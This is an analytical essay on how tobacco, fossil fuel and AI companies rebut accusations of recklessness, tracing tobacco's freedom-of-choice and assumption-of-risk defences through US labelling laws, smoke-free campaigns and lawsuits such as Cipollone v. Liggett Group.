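# How tobacco, fossil fuel and AI companies answer the charge of recklessness

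## What a counter-narrative is and how to tell whether it worked

Tobacco, fossil fuel and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have all had to answer the charge of recklessness, the accusation that they knowingly expose other people to serious harm for their own gain. A counter-narrative is a company's alternative to its critics' account, in which the same conduct looks acceptable or even necessary. It can flatly deny that the product hurts anyone, but many counter-narratives start by admitting the harm or don't mention it.

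Cigarette makers faced the charge in its bluntest form in the 1990s, when critics called them merchants of death. Lawsuits in the United States had made public internal industry papers indicating that the companies had known since at least the 1950s that smoking causes cancer, while denying it in public. *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues, 2012) draws on twelve confidential interviews that a market research firm held with senior staff of British American Tobacco (BAT) in December 1996. The staff repeatedly answered that BAT sold a legal product, and they thought it unfair for governments to treat cigarettes more harshly than alcohol or cars.

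The criminologist Ruth McKie makes the charge against the fossil fuel industry and its allies in the Peace and Justice Studies Association's *Climate Change Obstruction, Criminal Negligence and Ecological Collapse*, calling the obstruction of climate policy reckless and a purposeful decision by people protecting their own interests. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) quotes the kind of answer the industry gives. An official of the Massachusetts Petroleum Council said that people would starve if fossil fuel use ended tomorrow, because tractors would run out of fuel.

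The charge against AI companies is mostly about future harm. Critics say the leading developers are racing to build systems they do not know how to control. The developers and their allies answer that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them, and that this would be worse than the risks of going fast.

### Frames, excuses and legitimacy

Each of these answers changes what the argument is about, which is usually called framing. Most later work starts from the definition in Entman's *Framing* (1993), that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable and easier to remember. A full frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. In the critics' frame on smoking, the problem is disease, the cause is an industry that markets an addictive product, the judgment is that this is predatory, and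 the remedy is taxes, warnings and advertising bans. In the industry's frame, the problem is an intrusive state, the cause is health campaigners, the judgment is that adults deserve to run their own lives, and the remedy is to leave them alone. The industry's frame omits the death figures without contradicting them, and Entman thought that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes.

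Entman's main illustration of how much difference framing can make is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it. But the subjects were meeting an invented problem for the first time, with nobody arguing the other side, whereas people who hear about smoking or climate change have usually heard both sides for years. Entman acknowledged that people with firm convictions may resist a frame, and that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone.

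A second body of work explains why these answers so rarely defend harm as such. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, asked why young offenders break rules that they themselves believe in. Their answer was that offenders stretch the excuses which law and custom already allow, and that they do so before the act as well as after it. They listed five such excuses and gave each a slogan:

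- denial of responsibility ("I didn't mean it")
- denial of injury ("I didn't really hurt anybody")
- denial of the victim ("They had it coming to them")
- condemnation of the condemners ("Everybody's picking on me")
- appeal to higher loyalties ("I didn't do it for myself")

None of these attacks the rule. The offender agrees that hurting people is wrong and claims an exception.

Fooks and colleagues applied the idea to companies and added excuses that teenagers would rarely need, such as that the product is legal, that the conduct serves the greater good, and that it protects the weak. They also saw a difference of scale, because a delinquent uses an excuse mainly to ease his own conscience, while a company can broadcast its excuse and try to change society's norms to fit its conduct. Such an excuse can still be sincere. The BAT staff who spoke in confidence in 1996 were resentful and frustrated,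 and complained that their opponents' views had come to be accepted as facts.

The company stands to lose legitimacy, the general belief that an organisation's activity is proper. Delegitimization is the loss of that belief. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on its taking the organisation for granted. A company can lose one form and keep another; a town may disapprove of a refinery but still depend on it for wages. Each form also calls for a different repair, which is one reason the same company will talk about jobs to a finance minister and about liberty to its customers. Pragmatic legitimacy mattered a great deal to the tobacco industry. Governments long assumed that the industry made a net contribution to the national economy,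 and according to Fooks and colleagues, its political power weakened in the 1990s partly because World Bank research undermined that assumption.

### Four kinds of answer

In American criminal law, recklessness roughly means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The public charge is looser but has the same parts: the danger is serious, the company knows about it, the company imposes it, and nothing justifies doing so. The common answers differ in which part they dispute.

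Denial disputes the danger, for example by claiming that the link between smoking and cancer is unproven or that people are not causing global warming. It is the most complete answer to the charge of recklessness, because without harm there is nothing to excuse, but it is also the most vulnerable to contrary research.

Companies that shift responsibility to the user accept the danger, or at least do not contest it, but dispute who imposes it, on the grounds that smokers choose to smoke and motorists choose to drive. BP's "Know your carbon footprint" campaign, which Lamb and colleagues cite, invited people to calculate their annual emissions and pledge to cut them, and so moved attention from the seller of the fuel to the buyer. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, has made a serious argument for this position. It has pointed out that nobody transmits smoking to others against their will,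 as people do typhoid or cholera, and that if governments may discourage any risky private decision, they have no obvious place to stop. The argument is weakest where the user is addicted or was misled, and where the product harms people who did not choose to use it, which is called third-party harm.

The appeal to a greater good is a justification. The argument is that the product does damage but also lifts people out of poverty, keeps the lights on, or will cure diseases, and that these benefits matter more. Lamb and colleagues give examples ranging from coal companies to the Southern Baptist Convention. A bolder version presents the accused as the rescuer, as when the secretary general of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, called the industry "part of the solution to the scourge of climate change".

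Pointing to a worse rival is also a justification, but it rests on a comparison. The company need not be doing any good, as long as somebody else would do the same thing with worse results, so that restraint gains nothing. In climate politics, people often point to the emissions of China or any other country larger than their own. The British politician Nigel Farage, for instance, objected to closing smelters and steelworks in a nation that produces 1.8 percent of the world's carbon dioxide. AI developers have relied on this argument far more, because their rival is a competitor in a race as well as another source of the same harm.

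Attacks on the critics as hypocrites, zealots or nannies are extremely common and accompany all four kinds of answer. McKie (2018), in *Climate Change Counter Movement Neutralization Techniques*, sorted 805 statements by think tanks, front groups and similar bodies opposed to climate policy, and found such attacks, known as "condemnation of the condemners", in about 64 percent of them, both early and late in the period studied. These attacks are not a fifth kind of answer, because they don't account for the company's own conduct.

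The three answers that do not deny the harm are harder to refute than denial, because evidence of harm does not contradict them. Another study linking cigarettes to lung cancer refutes the claim that there is no link, but not the claim that adults may take the risk. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, similarly argue that fact-checking works badly on claims about who ought to act and what ought to come first, because people settle those largely by their values. Some of these answers do contain factual premises that can be checked, such as the claim that coal is what poor countries need or that China would overtake a slower America. Still, people can change their beliefs about a danger a good deal without changing what they will accept being done about it. DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026) reports that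 the share of Americans who believe global warming is happening rose from about 57 percent in 2010 to over 70 percent, while opposition to carbon prices and emissions standards stayed strong.

Denial does not always give way to the other answers, such as justification, and organisations have used them side by side. McKie compared each organisation's earliest statement with its latest, which in most cases dated from around 2015, and found some movement the other way. The share putting economic progress ahead of climate action fell from 48.3 to 32.1 percent, while the share saying that humans are not the cause of warming rose from 18.5 to 25 percent. These were non-profit groups, many of them ideological, and companies with shareholders and lawyers may behave differently.

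### Four tests

Four tests help to settle whether an answer worked, however clever it was. Did rules come later, or end up weaker, than they otherwise would have? Did courts accept the answer? Did public opinion move? Did the answer survive new evidence?

*The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016), which analysed 65 papers on the tobacco industry's political activity, identifies the outcomes to look for when companies oppose rules. The industry preferred to defeat a proposal outright. Failing that, it tried to delay or weaken it, as in 1993, when cigarette companies invoked trade agreements and delayed large health warnings on Canadian packs by 11 months. It also tried to prevent later rules, through methods such as preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own laws, and voluntary codes, such as the one BAT obtained in Uzbekistan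 in 1994 in place of planned legislation. Laws may also be repealed after they are enacted, and *Looking back and planning ahead* examines how this happened to the measures New Zealand had meant to use to end smoking. Counting only the laws passed would therefore miss much of what companies win, and an assessment also has to track what happens after the vote.

Courts are a harder audience because the company's own papers can come into evidence, its opponents can cross-examine its witnesses, and a judge or jury has to reach a decision. The same words may also mean something different there. Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, found that "freedom of choice" stands for liberty in the industry's publicity, but in litigation means that the smoker alone is to blame. A court can also accept an answer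 in part. Under comparative fault, a jury divides the blame by percentage and may cut the award by the injured person's share, so an answer can fail as a complete defence and still save the company money.

Polls need careful reading because the wording of a question frames the issue. Entman cites survey research in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question emphasized civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health. Polls are good evidence of a change in opinion only if they ask the same question over time or of comparable groups. It also matters which opinion changed, because people can believe in the danger, blame the company and oppose the rule in any combination. In the focus groups described in *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, one man said, "I can't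 blame the tobacco companies; it is still me." Another objected that smokers had never had a real choice, since they did not know what they were smoking. Even a company's own employees may not accept its story. McDaniel and Malone (2015) found that when Philip Morris adopted a new story about corporate responsibility, many employees were unconvinced, and some saw it as a threat to profits.

The last test is survival. An answer has survived if some audience with power over the company still acted on it after damaging evidence appeared. Repetition is not enough, because a company can keep giving an answer that nobody outside it believes. The damaging evidence may concern the product, such as the findings on second-hand smoke, or what the company knew, as when historians compared ExxonMobil's internal discussions of climate risk with the doubts it expressed in public. The consumer choice argument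 has at least stayed in use. *Tobacco industry messaging around harm* finds it throughout the press releases and annual reports of BAT and Philip Morris International from 2011 to 2021, often in support of newer products.

The tests can give different results. An answer may hold off legislation for twenty years and then fail to convince a jury, so anyone judging whether it worked has to specify the audience and the period.

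### Why success is hard to attribute

When a bill dies after an industry has argued against it, the argument may not be the reason. The industry also had money, lobbyists, friends in office and a product that millions of people bought every day, and any of these might have been enough. Ulucanlar and colleagues treat arguments and actions as parts of one operation, and the tobacco industry evidently did too. Philip Morris wrote in a 1989 document that it would "need to talk in a variety of voices", including those of independent scientists and of the smoker. When a legislator repeats a line that came from a scientist on a company grant, it is not obvious whether the line or the grant made the difference. Bailey attributes the pace and shape of American smoking control to a mix of economic, social and political forces that is hard to describe simply.

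It is just as hard to establish that a counter-narrative failed. Tobacco's political decline in the 1990s followed several changes close together: wide acceptance that smoking is addictive and that second-hand smoke is dangerous, the new economic research, the release of the industry's internal papers, and the exposure of its habit of speaking through third parties. Nobody can say how the freedom-of-choice argument would have fared against only one of these changes.

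Some evidence comes closer to isolating the argument's effect. When a jury assigns a smoker 40 percent of the blame, that figure indicates how far the jurors accepted the argument. Researchers can show a message to half their subjects and withhold it from the rest. A governor may cite the argument as the reason for a veto, though politicians also give respectable reasons for decisions they have already made. Much of the research on corporate rhetoric does not measure this effect. Lamb and colleagues, for example, say that they catalogued arguments and did not measure how far those arguments change behaviour or policy preferences.

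A company's interest in an argument does not make the argument false. Lamb and colleagues grant that "discourses of delay" often contain partial truths and that people may offer them in good faith. Other scholars objected that oil lobbyists and poor households can raise the same worry about what climate policy will cost those households. In response, Lamb and Mattila proposed judging intent by the speaker's material interests, behaviour and track record. This is a sensible guide to sincerity, though they admit it is subjective and imprecise, but it cannot establish whether a claim is true. For example, a coal company profits from saying that poor people need electricity, and they do need it. The dispute is over whether coal is the best way to supply it, and the company's motives don't affect the answer.

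Most research on these answers comes from people who had already taken a side. Lamb and colleagues wrote to help advocates of climate action recognise and counter the arguments, and Ulucanlar and colleagues started from a critical view of the tobacco industry. Sykes and Matza said they were concerned with how an excuse deflects blame, not whether it is valid. All three are good guides to what an answer does for a company, but judging whether the answer is true requires other evidence, such as mortality figures, electricity prices and the state of Chinese AI.

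## Tobacco's freedom-of-choice case against smoking rules

When cancer research first frightened their customers, cigarette companies began by disputing the research. For roughly two decades, they hardly used the freedom-of-choice defence in public. In that defence, they argued that informed adults choose to smoke and that rules against smoking violate their liberty.

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, but most smokers learned of the danger from magazines in the early 1950s. Tobacco in History and Culture's *Anti-Smoking Movement from 1950* (2016) singles out "Smokers Are Getting Scared", an article by Roy Norr, a former public relations consultant, in the October 1952 *Christian Herald*. Late in 1953 researchers reported that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice produced tumours. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies turned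 to John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm, and in 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, because they could use it to create doubt.

At that time, the companies' public case consisted almost entirely of casting doubt on the harms of smoking. *Framing health* (Berkeley Media Studies Group, 2013) summarises a study by Dorfman, Cheyne and colleagues of national newspapers, industry papers and congressional records from 1952 to 1965. More than three-quarters of the industry documents denied that cigarettes harm health. Smokers' own responsibility hardly ever came up in the documents or the news. The companies questioned the government's right to act, but only in their internal papers. In public, people assumed the government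 should act and argued about how.

The tobacco industry could still have argued that smoking was a free choice. Brandt (1990), in *The Cigarette, Risk, and American Culture*, notes that some people in the debate over the cancer findings held that the state should stay out because nobody had to smoke, and that by 1964 polls showed most Americans already associated cigarettes with cancer. But the industry was not ready to admit that smoking was risky, and saying that its customers had accepted the risk would have come close to doing so.

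### The labelling act of 1965

In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that the death rate from lung cancer was 1,000 percent higher among men who smoked cigarettes than among non-smokers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed compulsory warnings the same month. Tobacco companies were most worried by a draft that mentioned death rates, and they responded with lobbying and a publicity campaign about tobacco's importance to the economy (Friedman, 2025, *When Cigarette Warning Labels Led to a Crackdown on Smoking*). By June the FTC had dropped the death rates and agreed to let manufacturers choose their own wording. Its rule still required them to state, on every pack and in every advertisement, that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases".

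Congress intervened before the FTC could enforce the rule. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of July 1965 required each pack to carry one sentence: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The warning no longer mentioned cancer or death, and the Act did not require one in advertisements. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court observed that Congress had effectively adopted half of the FTC's regulation.

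The companies gained more from the act's "Preemption" section. It prohibited federal agencies, states and cities from requiring any other statement about smoking and health on packs, or any health statement at all in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes. New York and several other states had already begun writing their own rules. The act's declared purpose was to spare the national economy "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" regulations, and AI companies later made a similar argument against state laws. The historian Sarah Milov told Friedman that the industry made preemption its overall strategy because Congress was friendlier to it than the agencies were. A history in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy quotes a *New York Times* editorial from the time that called the act "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation".

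The bar on advertising rules was due to lapse in 1969, and the FTC and several states prepared beforehand to act again. Congress then strengthened the label to say that smoking "is dangerous" and banned cigarette advertisements from radio and television. It also widened the preemption, barring states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" on cigarette advertising or promotion that was based on smoking and health. Even the broadcast ban helped the companies, because it ended broadcasters' obligation to carry free anti-smoking messages to balance the advertisements. In *Compromise or Capitulation* (2009), Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks judge that those messages affected the public more than the advertisements did. All three were long-standing opponents of the industry, and they somewhat overstate the 1965 act when they say it blocked every local control on advertising, because the Supreme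 Court held that it blocked only compulsory statements. The broader bar came with the later law and lasted until 2009, when Congress allowed states to restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising but not its content (statute text, GovInfo).

The tobacco industry won weaker and later rules in the 1960s through doubt about the harms of smoking, tobacco's economic importance and allies in Congress. The freedom-of-choice defence had very little to do with it. That defence became more useful from 1966, when cigarette packs sold in the United States had to carry a government warning and the companies could say that smokers were informed. They saw early on that this might protect them against lawsuits.

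### The turn to personal responsibility

*The origins of personal responsibility rhetoric in news coverage* (Mejia, Dorfman and colleagues, 2014) analysed coverage from 1966 to 1991 and found that industry representatives began regularly arguing in 1977 that smoking was a personal matter and not the companies' responsibility. By the mid-1980s this was the industry's dominant public argument.

Tobacco companies were using this kind of language before Ronald Reagan, with whom Americans tend to associate it, became president in 1981, so they didn't borrow it from his administration. The dates don't show that Reagan's supporters learned it from the companies either, since many people were complaining about government in the late 1970s. News coverage also doesn't show how many readers agreed, because it records only what spokesmen said and reporters printed.

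The argument also changed as the threat changed. *Food industry messaging pulled from Big Tobacco playbook* (Mejia, 2014) describes an early 1970s version based on liberty, in which smoking was a personal freedom that regulation violated. In the 1980s, when smokers and their families were suing, the companies described smoking as an informed choice for which the smoker alone was responsible. Mejia dates the liberty version a few years before the study found it in regular use, so there were probably scattered examples first.

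Through the 1980s, tobacco companies defended smoking as a free choice whose risks everybody knew, while also maintaining that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful. These positions are hard to reconcile, but they suited different audiences, and a company needed only one to succeed at a time.

### Other people's lungs

Research on secondhand smoke undermined the freedom-of-choice defence, which depends on smokers risking only their own health. Studies from the early 1980s onward indicated that non-smokers who lived with smokers had higher rates of lung cancer, and in 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes disease in healthy non-smokers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classed it as a human carcinogen at the end of 1992, after Philip Morris and its allies had delayed the assessment by two and a half years. Liberals usually hold that people should be left alone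 unless they harm others, and smoking now met that condition for restriction because it harmed people who had not chosen to smoke, such as flight attendants working in smoke-filled cabins.

Restrictions on where people could smoke spread quickly after that. Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1988 and up to six hours in 1989. By 2000 the ban covered all flights to and from the United States. Glantz and colleagues call the airline ban the one unequivocal success that public health had won against tobacco in Congress. States and cities led on other restrictions, partly because the labelling acts had never dealt with where people smoke. California banned smoking in restaurants and most other indoor workplaces in 1995 and in bars in 1998. Ireland banned it in workplaces nationwide, including pubs, in 2004.

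Tobacco companies answered that smoking around other people was a matter of manners, which smokers and non-smokers could settle with courtesy and common sense. Philip Morris called its version "accommodation". *The so-called "Spanish model"* describes the international programme that the company introduced to win goodwill among legislators and prevent bans. Under "Courtesy of Choice", hotels and restaurants created smoking and non-smoking rooms and relied on ventilation to keep them apart. "Traditional Hospitality", intended for small cafés and bars, did not separate smokers from non-smokers. An international hotel and restaurant association ran the programmes, while Philip Morris planned and paid for them, with the stated aim of preserving "the social acceptability of smoking". An internal company plan proposed presenting separate sections and ventilation as the only rational solution for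 a democratic society, and the EPA as deserving the attacks on it. Accommodation offered something to customers who disliked smoke, but very little to waiters, who had to work in both rooms.

The industry also needed smokers to speak for themselves, so in 1993 it created the National Smokers Alliance, which campaigned nationally from 1994 to 1999 against strict regulation and higher tobacco taxes. *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007) calls the alliance a front group that a public relations firm built with tobacco money. The alliance recruited like a political campaign, paying hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed students, to sign up members. SourceWatch's *National Smokers Alliance* adds that the alliance left the names of its corporate funders off its materials. Members may have sincerely resented the new rules, but legislators who received their letters could not easily tell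 how much of the opposition Philip Morris had paid to organise.

Some people who made the argument were neither paid by tobacco companies nor smokers themselves. In *Nannyism fuels the anti-smoking crusade*, Hayward (1993), writing as a non-smoker at a San Francisco think tank, mocked the strict smoking law in the university town of Davis, California. Hayward joked that the police there would arrest Sharon Stone's character in *Basic Instinct* for lighting up. Philip Morris's corporate affairs department circulated the column to its directors in June 1993.

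None of this stopped smoke-free laws, though it surely slowed some of them. Opposition had shrunk by the late 2000s, when the European Union worked on a common smoke-free policy. *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy* counts 35 consultation submissions from tobacco-related organisations and 81 from health-related ones. Its interviewees were surprised at how little the tobacco companies lobbied, given how fiercely they had fought national laws. Other businesses feared being associated with the tobacco companies.

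### Project Sunrise

Philip Morris had anticipated this isolation. It regarded its loss of legitimacy as a business problem, and in 1996 it began Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to reverse that loss. The company wanted to be known as responsible and to keep its political influence, its customers and its ability to hire good people.

TobaccoTactics' *Project Sunrise* quotes the planning papers. In January 1996, Joshua Slavitt, who worked on policy issues at the company, proposed gathering intelligence on anti-smoking groups, reducing their funding, damaging their credibility and befriending the "moderate" ones. He aimed to disrupt the movement's cohesion and draw attention to "prohibitionists". The Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, had recommended much the same in 1991: "Seizing the political center and forcing the anti-smokers to an extreme". Slavitt also wanted to warn the public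 that health campaigners would move on from tobacco to alcohol and then red meat.

Philip Morris hoped to divide its critics over youth smoking. Nearly everybody agrees that children should not smoke, and the company could say so and support laws against youth smoking without weakening its freedom-of-choice defence. If the real problem is children smoking, then adult smoking is not a problem, and anyone who still objects to it starts to look like a prohibitionist.

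Philip Morris used the same reasoning to support federal regulation. In a 1998 legal paper quoted by Glantz and colleagues, the company said that reasonable oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "would continue to permit adults to assume the *inherent* risks of smoking", while the government took on the job of keeping them informed. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009 with the company's support. The law forbids the agency to reduce the nicotine in cigarettes to zero or to ban them, so the agency cannot take away adults' right to buy them. The law also restricts marketing to young people and requires large graphic warnings, and major health organisations had campaigned for it too.

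The project was less successful at regaining moral approval. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) describes how the company failed to find a social value it could claim. Many employees distrusted the new language of responsibility, but others took it seriously and suggested radical ways of preventing youth smoking. McDaniel and Malone found in their later study of the company's staff that it adopted none of these suggestions.

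### What is right in the argument

The argument for adult choice can be sound even when tobacco companies pay for it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. People often trade some length of life for pleasure, by climbing mountains or eating badly, and no official knows what a particular pleasure is worth to someone else. The state is not entitled to correct a smoker who understands and accepts the risk. A consistent liberal can even dispute part of the case for smoke-free laws, by arguing that a bar's owner may set its rules and that people who dislike smoke can drink or work elsewhere. That argument is fairly convincing for customers but much less so for staff who need the job.

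Many people who welcome smoke-free restaurants still accept the core of the freedom-of-choice argument. Some American employers refuse to hire anyone who smokes, even at home, usually to save on healthcare. In *Smoking or My Job*, McDaniel, Cadman and colleagues (2015) studied 1,159 news items from 1995 to 2013 about these policies and note that the policies have little public support. Civil libertarians object that what employees do in private is not their employer's business. The tobacco industry has funded some of the American Civil Liberties Union's work. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

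The strongest reply is that nicotine is addictive, as the Surgeon General concluded in 1988. Most smokers also start in their teens, before anyone would treat them as competent to accept a lifelong risk. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 68 percent of American adult smokers wanted to quit in 2015, but only about 7 percent had recently quit. For those who want to quit, a tax or a workplace smoking ban may support a choice they have already made but cannot carry out. The companies also spent decades disputing the facts smokers needed to make an informed choice, so it is hard to see how they could rely on smokers' consent.

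Addiction does not completely defeat the freedom-of-choice objection, though. Brandt reported in 1990 that half of all living Americans who had ever smoked had quit, so nicotine leaves people some power to decide. Addiction therefore weakens the objection to some rules more than others. Warnings and advertising restrictions leave adults free to buy cigarettes, and liberals have little reason to oppose either. They have more reason to oppose a ban on sales to adults, because it also stops smokers who know the risk, could quit and would rather not.

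### Plain packs and generational bans

The industry has often used the freedom-of-choice argument where it is weakest. Australia's plain packaging law, in force since December 2012, removed logos and brand colours from cigarette packs, but adults could still buy the same cigarettes. The companies and their allies still attacked it as the work of a "nanny state", a government that treats adults as children. Tobacco in Australia, a reference work on tobacco control, records that supporters of choice launched a Tobacco and Alcohol Party in August 2011. The party's official Facebook page had 31 members at the time and was gone by the end of 2016.

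In court the companies argued about property, telling Australia's High Court that the plain packaging law amounted to taking their trademarks. They lost in August 2012. Philip Morris's Asian subsidiary lost a separate claim under an investment treaty, and governments that challenged the law at the World Trade Organization also lost. But the threat of similar suits delayed New Zealand's plain packaging law by several years, according to *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*. While that law was pending, British American Tobacco ran an advertisement against it showing a customer in front of a fridge full of plainly labelled beer, with the words "I don't mind if alcohol is next". In 1972, the chairman of Rothmans in Australia had similarly predicted that butter, milk and liquor would be next, in response to a proposed warning label on cigarettes.

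The freedom-of-choice argument is much stronger against generational bans. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Bill makes it an offence ever to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, so one day a shop will be able to sell it to a fifty-year-old but not to a forty-nine-year-old. The bill takes a choice away from competent adults and treats them differently according to when they were born. Its supporters answer that almost nobody starts smoking late in life, so the ban mostly prevents new addictions. New Zealand enacted a similar rule but repealed it in 2024 before it took effect. The House of Commons passed the British bill by 366 votes to 41 in March 2025.

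## The smoker's choice as a defence in court

The freedom-of-choice argument could delay or weaken a rule when used against legislators, but in court it could defeat a claim completely. Friedman and colleagues contrast its use in court, where lawyers blamed the smoker, with the industry's publicity, which appealed to liberty. In 1991 and 1992, for example, Philip Morris toured the country with a copy of the Bill of Rights. SourceWatch's *Personal Responsibility* puts the cost of the tour at $60 million and mentions a "Spirit of Liberty" poster contest for children. Friedman and colleagues nevertheless think the courtroom argument influenced the industry's shift to emphasising personal responsibility in public.

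Lawyers call the smoker's choice defence "assumption of risk". *Casting blame on the tobacco victim* (1999), by Daynard and Gottlieb, explains that a defendant traditionally had to prove that the injured person understood the danger, faced it voluntarily and was willing to accept it. If the defendant proved all of this, the injured person got nothing. Daynard and Gottlieb, lawyers who supported suits against the tobacco industry, stress that the test is demanding. A smoker may know that cigarettes are unhealthy without knowing the odds of lung cancer or how hard it will be to stop.

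### What the warning label did for the companies

*Assumption of Risk and the Role of Health Warnings Labels* (2020), which reviews company records from 1964, finds that tobacco industry lawyers were planning to use warning labels as a legal defence within days of the Surgeon General's report that year. They discussed drafting the legislation themselves, and the labelling act of 1965 gave them the single mild caution they wanted. After that, a company could tell a jury that the pack had carried a warning every time the plaintiff took out a cigarette.

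The legal profession was at first sympathetic to the tobacco companies. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, wrote that "good tobacco is not unreasonably dangerous" merely because smoking may be harmful. According to Daynard and Gottlieb, California passed a law in 1987 that for ten years kept individual smokers from suing, and Texas passed a similar law in 1993. *Personal Choice and Civil Code Section 1714.45*, Glick and Escher's article on the California law, expected the new suits to fail as the old ones had, because the public knew about the "alleged risks of smoking" and smokers had made a personal choice.

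The word "alleged" let the companies avoid admitting that the risks were real. In the first lawsuits, from 1954 onward, they had won by disputing that smoking caused the plaintiff's cancer. When that position became untenable in the 1980s, they switched to insisting that the risks were common knowledge, according to *Tobacco Litigation, E-Cigarettes, and the Cigarette Endgame*. But they did not fully give up the first position. A lawyer for British American Tobacco, quoted in *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, called the American approach a "tightrope policy", under which no manufacturer could say that smoking was either bad or good for people. Colleagues abroad found this too rigid, because it stopped them from recommending moderate smoking.

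American courts let defendants argue in the alternative, so a company could say that cigarettes had not caused the cancer and that, if they had, the smoker knew the risk. Proctor (2006), in *Everyone knew but no one had proof*, describes how historians working for the industry supported both arguments. They testified that ordinary people had always known cigarettes were harmful, and also that doctors still had honest doubts long after the 1950s. These claims can both be true, since people often suspect a danger before scientists establish it, but they are much harder to reconcile with the companies' own decades of public denial. The risk was also less widely known than the defence required. Daynard and Gottlieb cite a 1999 survey in which only 40 percent of smokers thought they had a higher than average risk of cancer.

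The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* counted forty historians on the industry's side and two, including Proctor, who were then testifying for smokers.

### Rose Cipollone's 80 percent

Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who had smoked since her teens, sued three cigarette makers in 1983. She died of lung cancer the next year, and her husband Antonio continued the case. The industry's lawyers prepared by running mock trials, and Risi and Proctor's *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth* quotes what the lawyers learned. Jurors who thought about corporate misconduct tended to favour the smoker, while those who thought about the smoker's choices and history tended to favour the company. "In essence, the well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff," the lawyers wrote. The mock jurors surprised them by rating Cipollone and her family as the best witnesses for the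 defence, because relatives could testify to how often they had warned her.

The real jury also saw some of the companies' documents. The encyclopedia entry *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* quotes a 1961 report in which Liggett described cigarette ingredients as "cancer-causing" and "poisonous", but also as "stimulating, pleasurable, and flavorful". On 13 June 1988 the jury found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966 and that this failure contributed to Cipollone's death. It rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy, and assigned 80 percent of the blame to Cipollone and 20 percent to Liggett.

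Under New Jersey's version of comparative fault, people who bear more than half the blame cannot recover damages, so the family got nothing for the claim about warnings. The jury did award Antonio Cipollone $400,000, the first damages any jury had awarded in a tobacco case, because Liggett had broken an express warranty, a promise about its product that it had made to customers before 1966. Comparative fault did not apply to the warranty claim, so the smoker's choice was no defence to it.

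An appeals court overturned the award, and the case went to the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the justices held that the 1965 act did not block damages suits, but that the 1969 act blocked many claims that companies should have given stronger warnings after it took effect. Companies could therefore use the label both as evidence that the smoker knew the risk and as a legal bar to claims that smokers should have been told more. Smokers could still sue over broken promises, conspiracy and some kinds of fraud. Antonio Cipollone had died in 1990, and the family dropped the suit later in 1992 without collecting anything.

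The tobacco industry used to boast that it had not lost a case in forty years, which was true only if one ignored verdicts that were later overturned. The boast became harder to make after plaintiffs' lawyers began obtaining large numbers of internal documents in 1994. Daynard and Gottlieb compare two trials from 1996. In one, the jury saw evidence that Brown & Williamson had hidden what it knew about addiction, and it awarded Grady Carter and his wife $750,000, even though Carter had testified: "I am responsible. I bought Lucky Strikes." In the other, the jury did not see such evidence and decided that the smoker had assumed the risk. Two trials with different smokers and lawyers can't settle whether the evidence made the difference, but later verdicts fit the same pattern. In 1999 a San Francisco jury awarded Patricia Henley $51.5 million, most of it to punish Philip Morris, and the foreman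 described the jurors as angry.

In these trials the companies had chosen not to ask juries to divide the blame. Daynard and Gottlieb suspect they were gambling that jurors who thought the smoker partly at fault, and could not reduce the award, would find for the company outright. The gamble made sense as long as jurors disliked the plaintiff more than the defendant, but the documents made that less likely.

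### The states had not chosen to smoke

State governments avoided the defence that smokers had chosen their risk by suing over the states' own costs. In May 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent on treating poor people with smoking-related diseases, mainly through the public health insurance programme Medicaid. Other states followed. The states argued that even if smokers had chosen the risk, the taxpayers who paid their hospital bills had not. Like secondhand smoke, these costs harmed people other than the smoker, though the harm was financial rather than physical.

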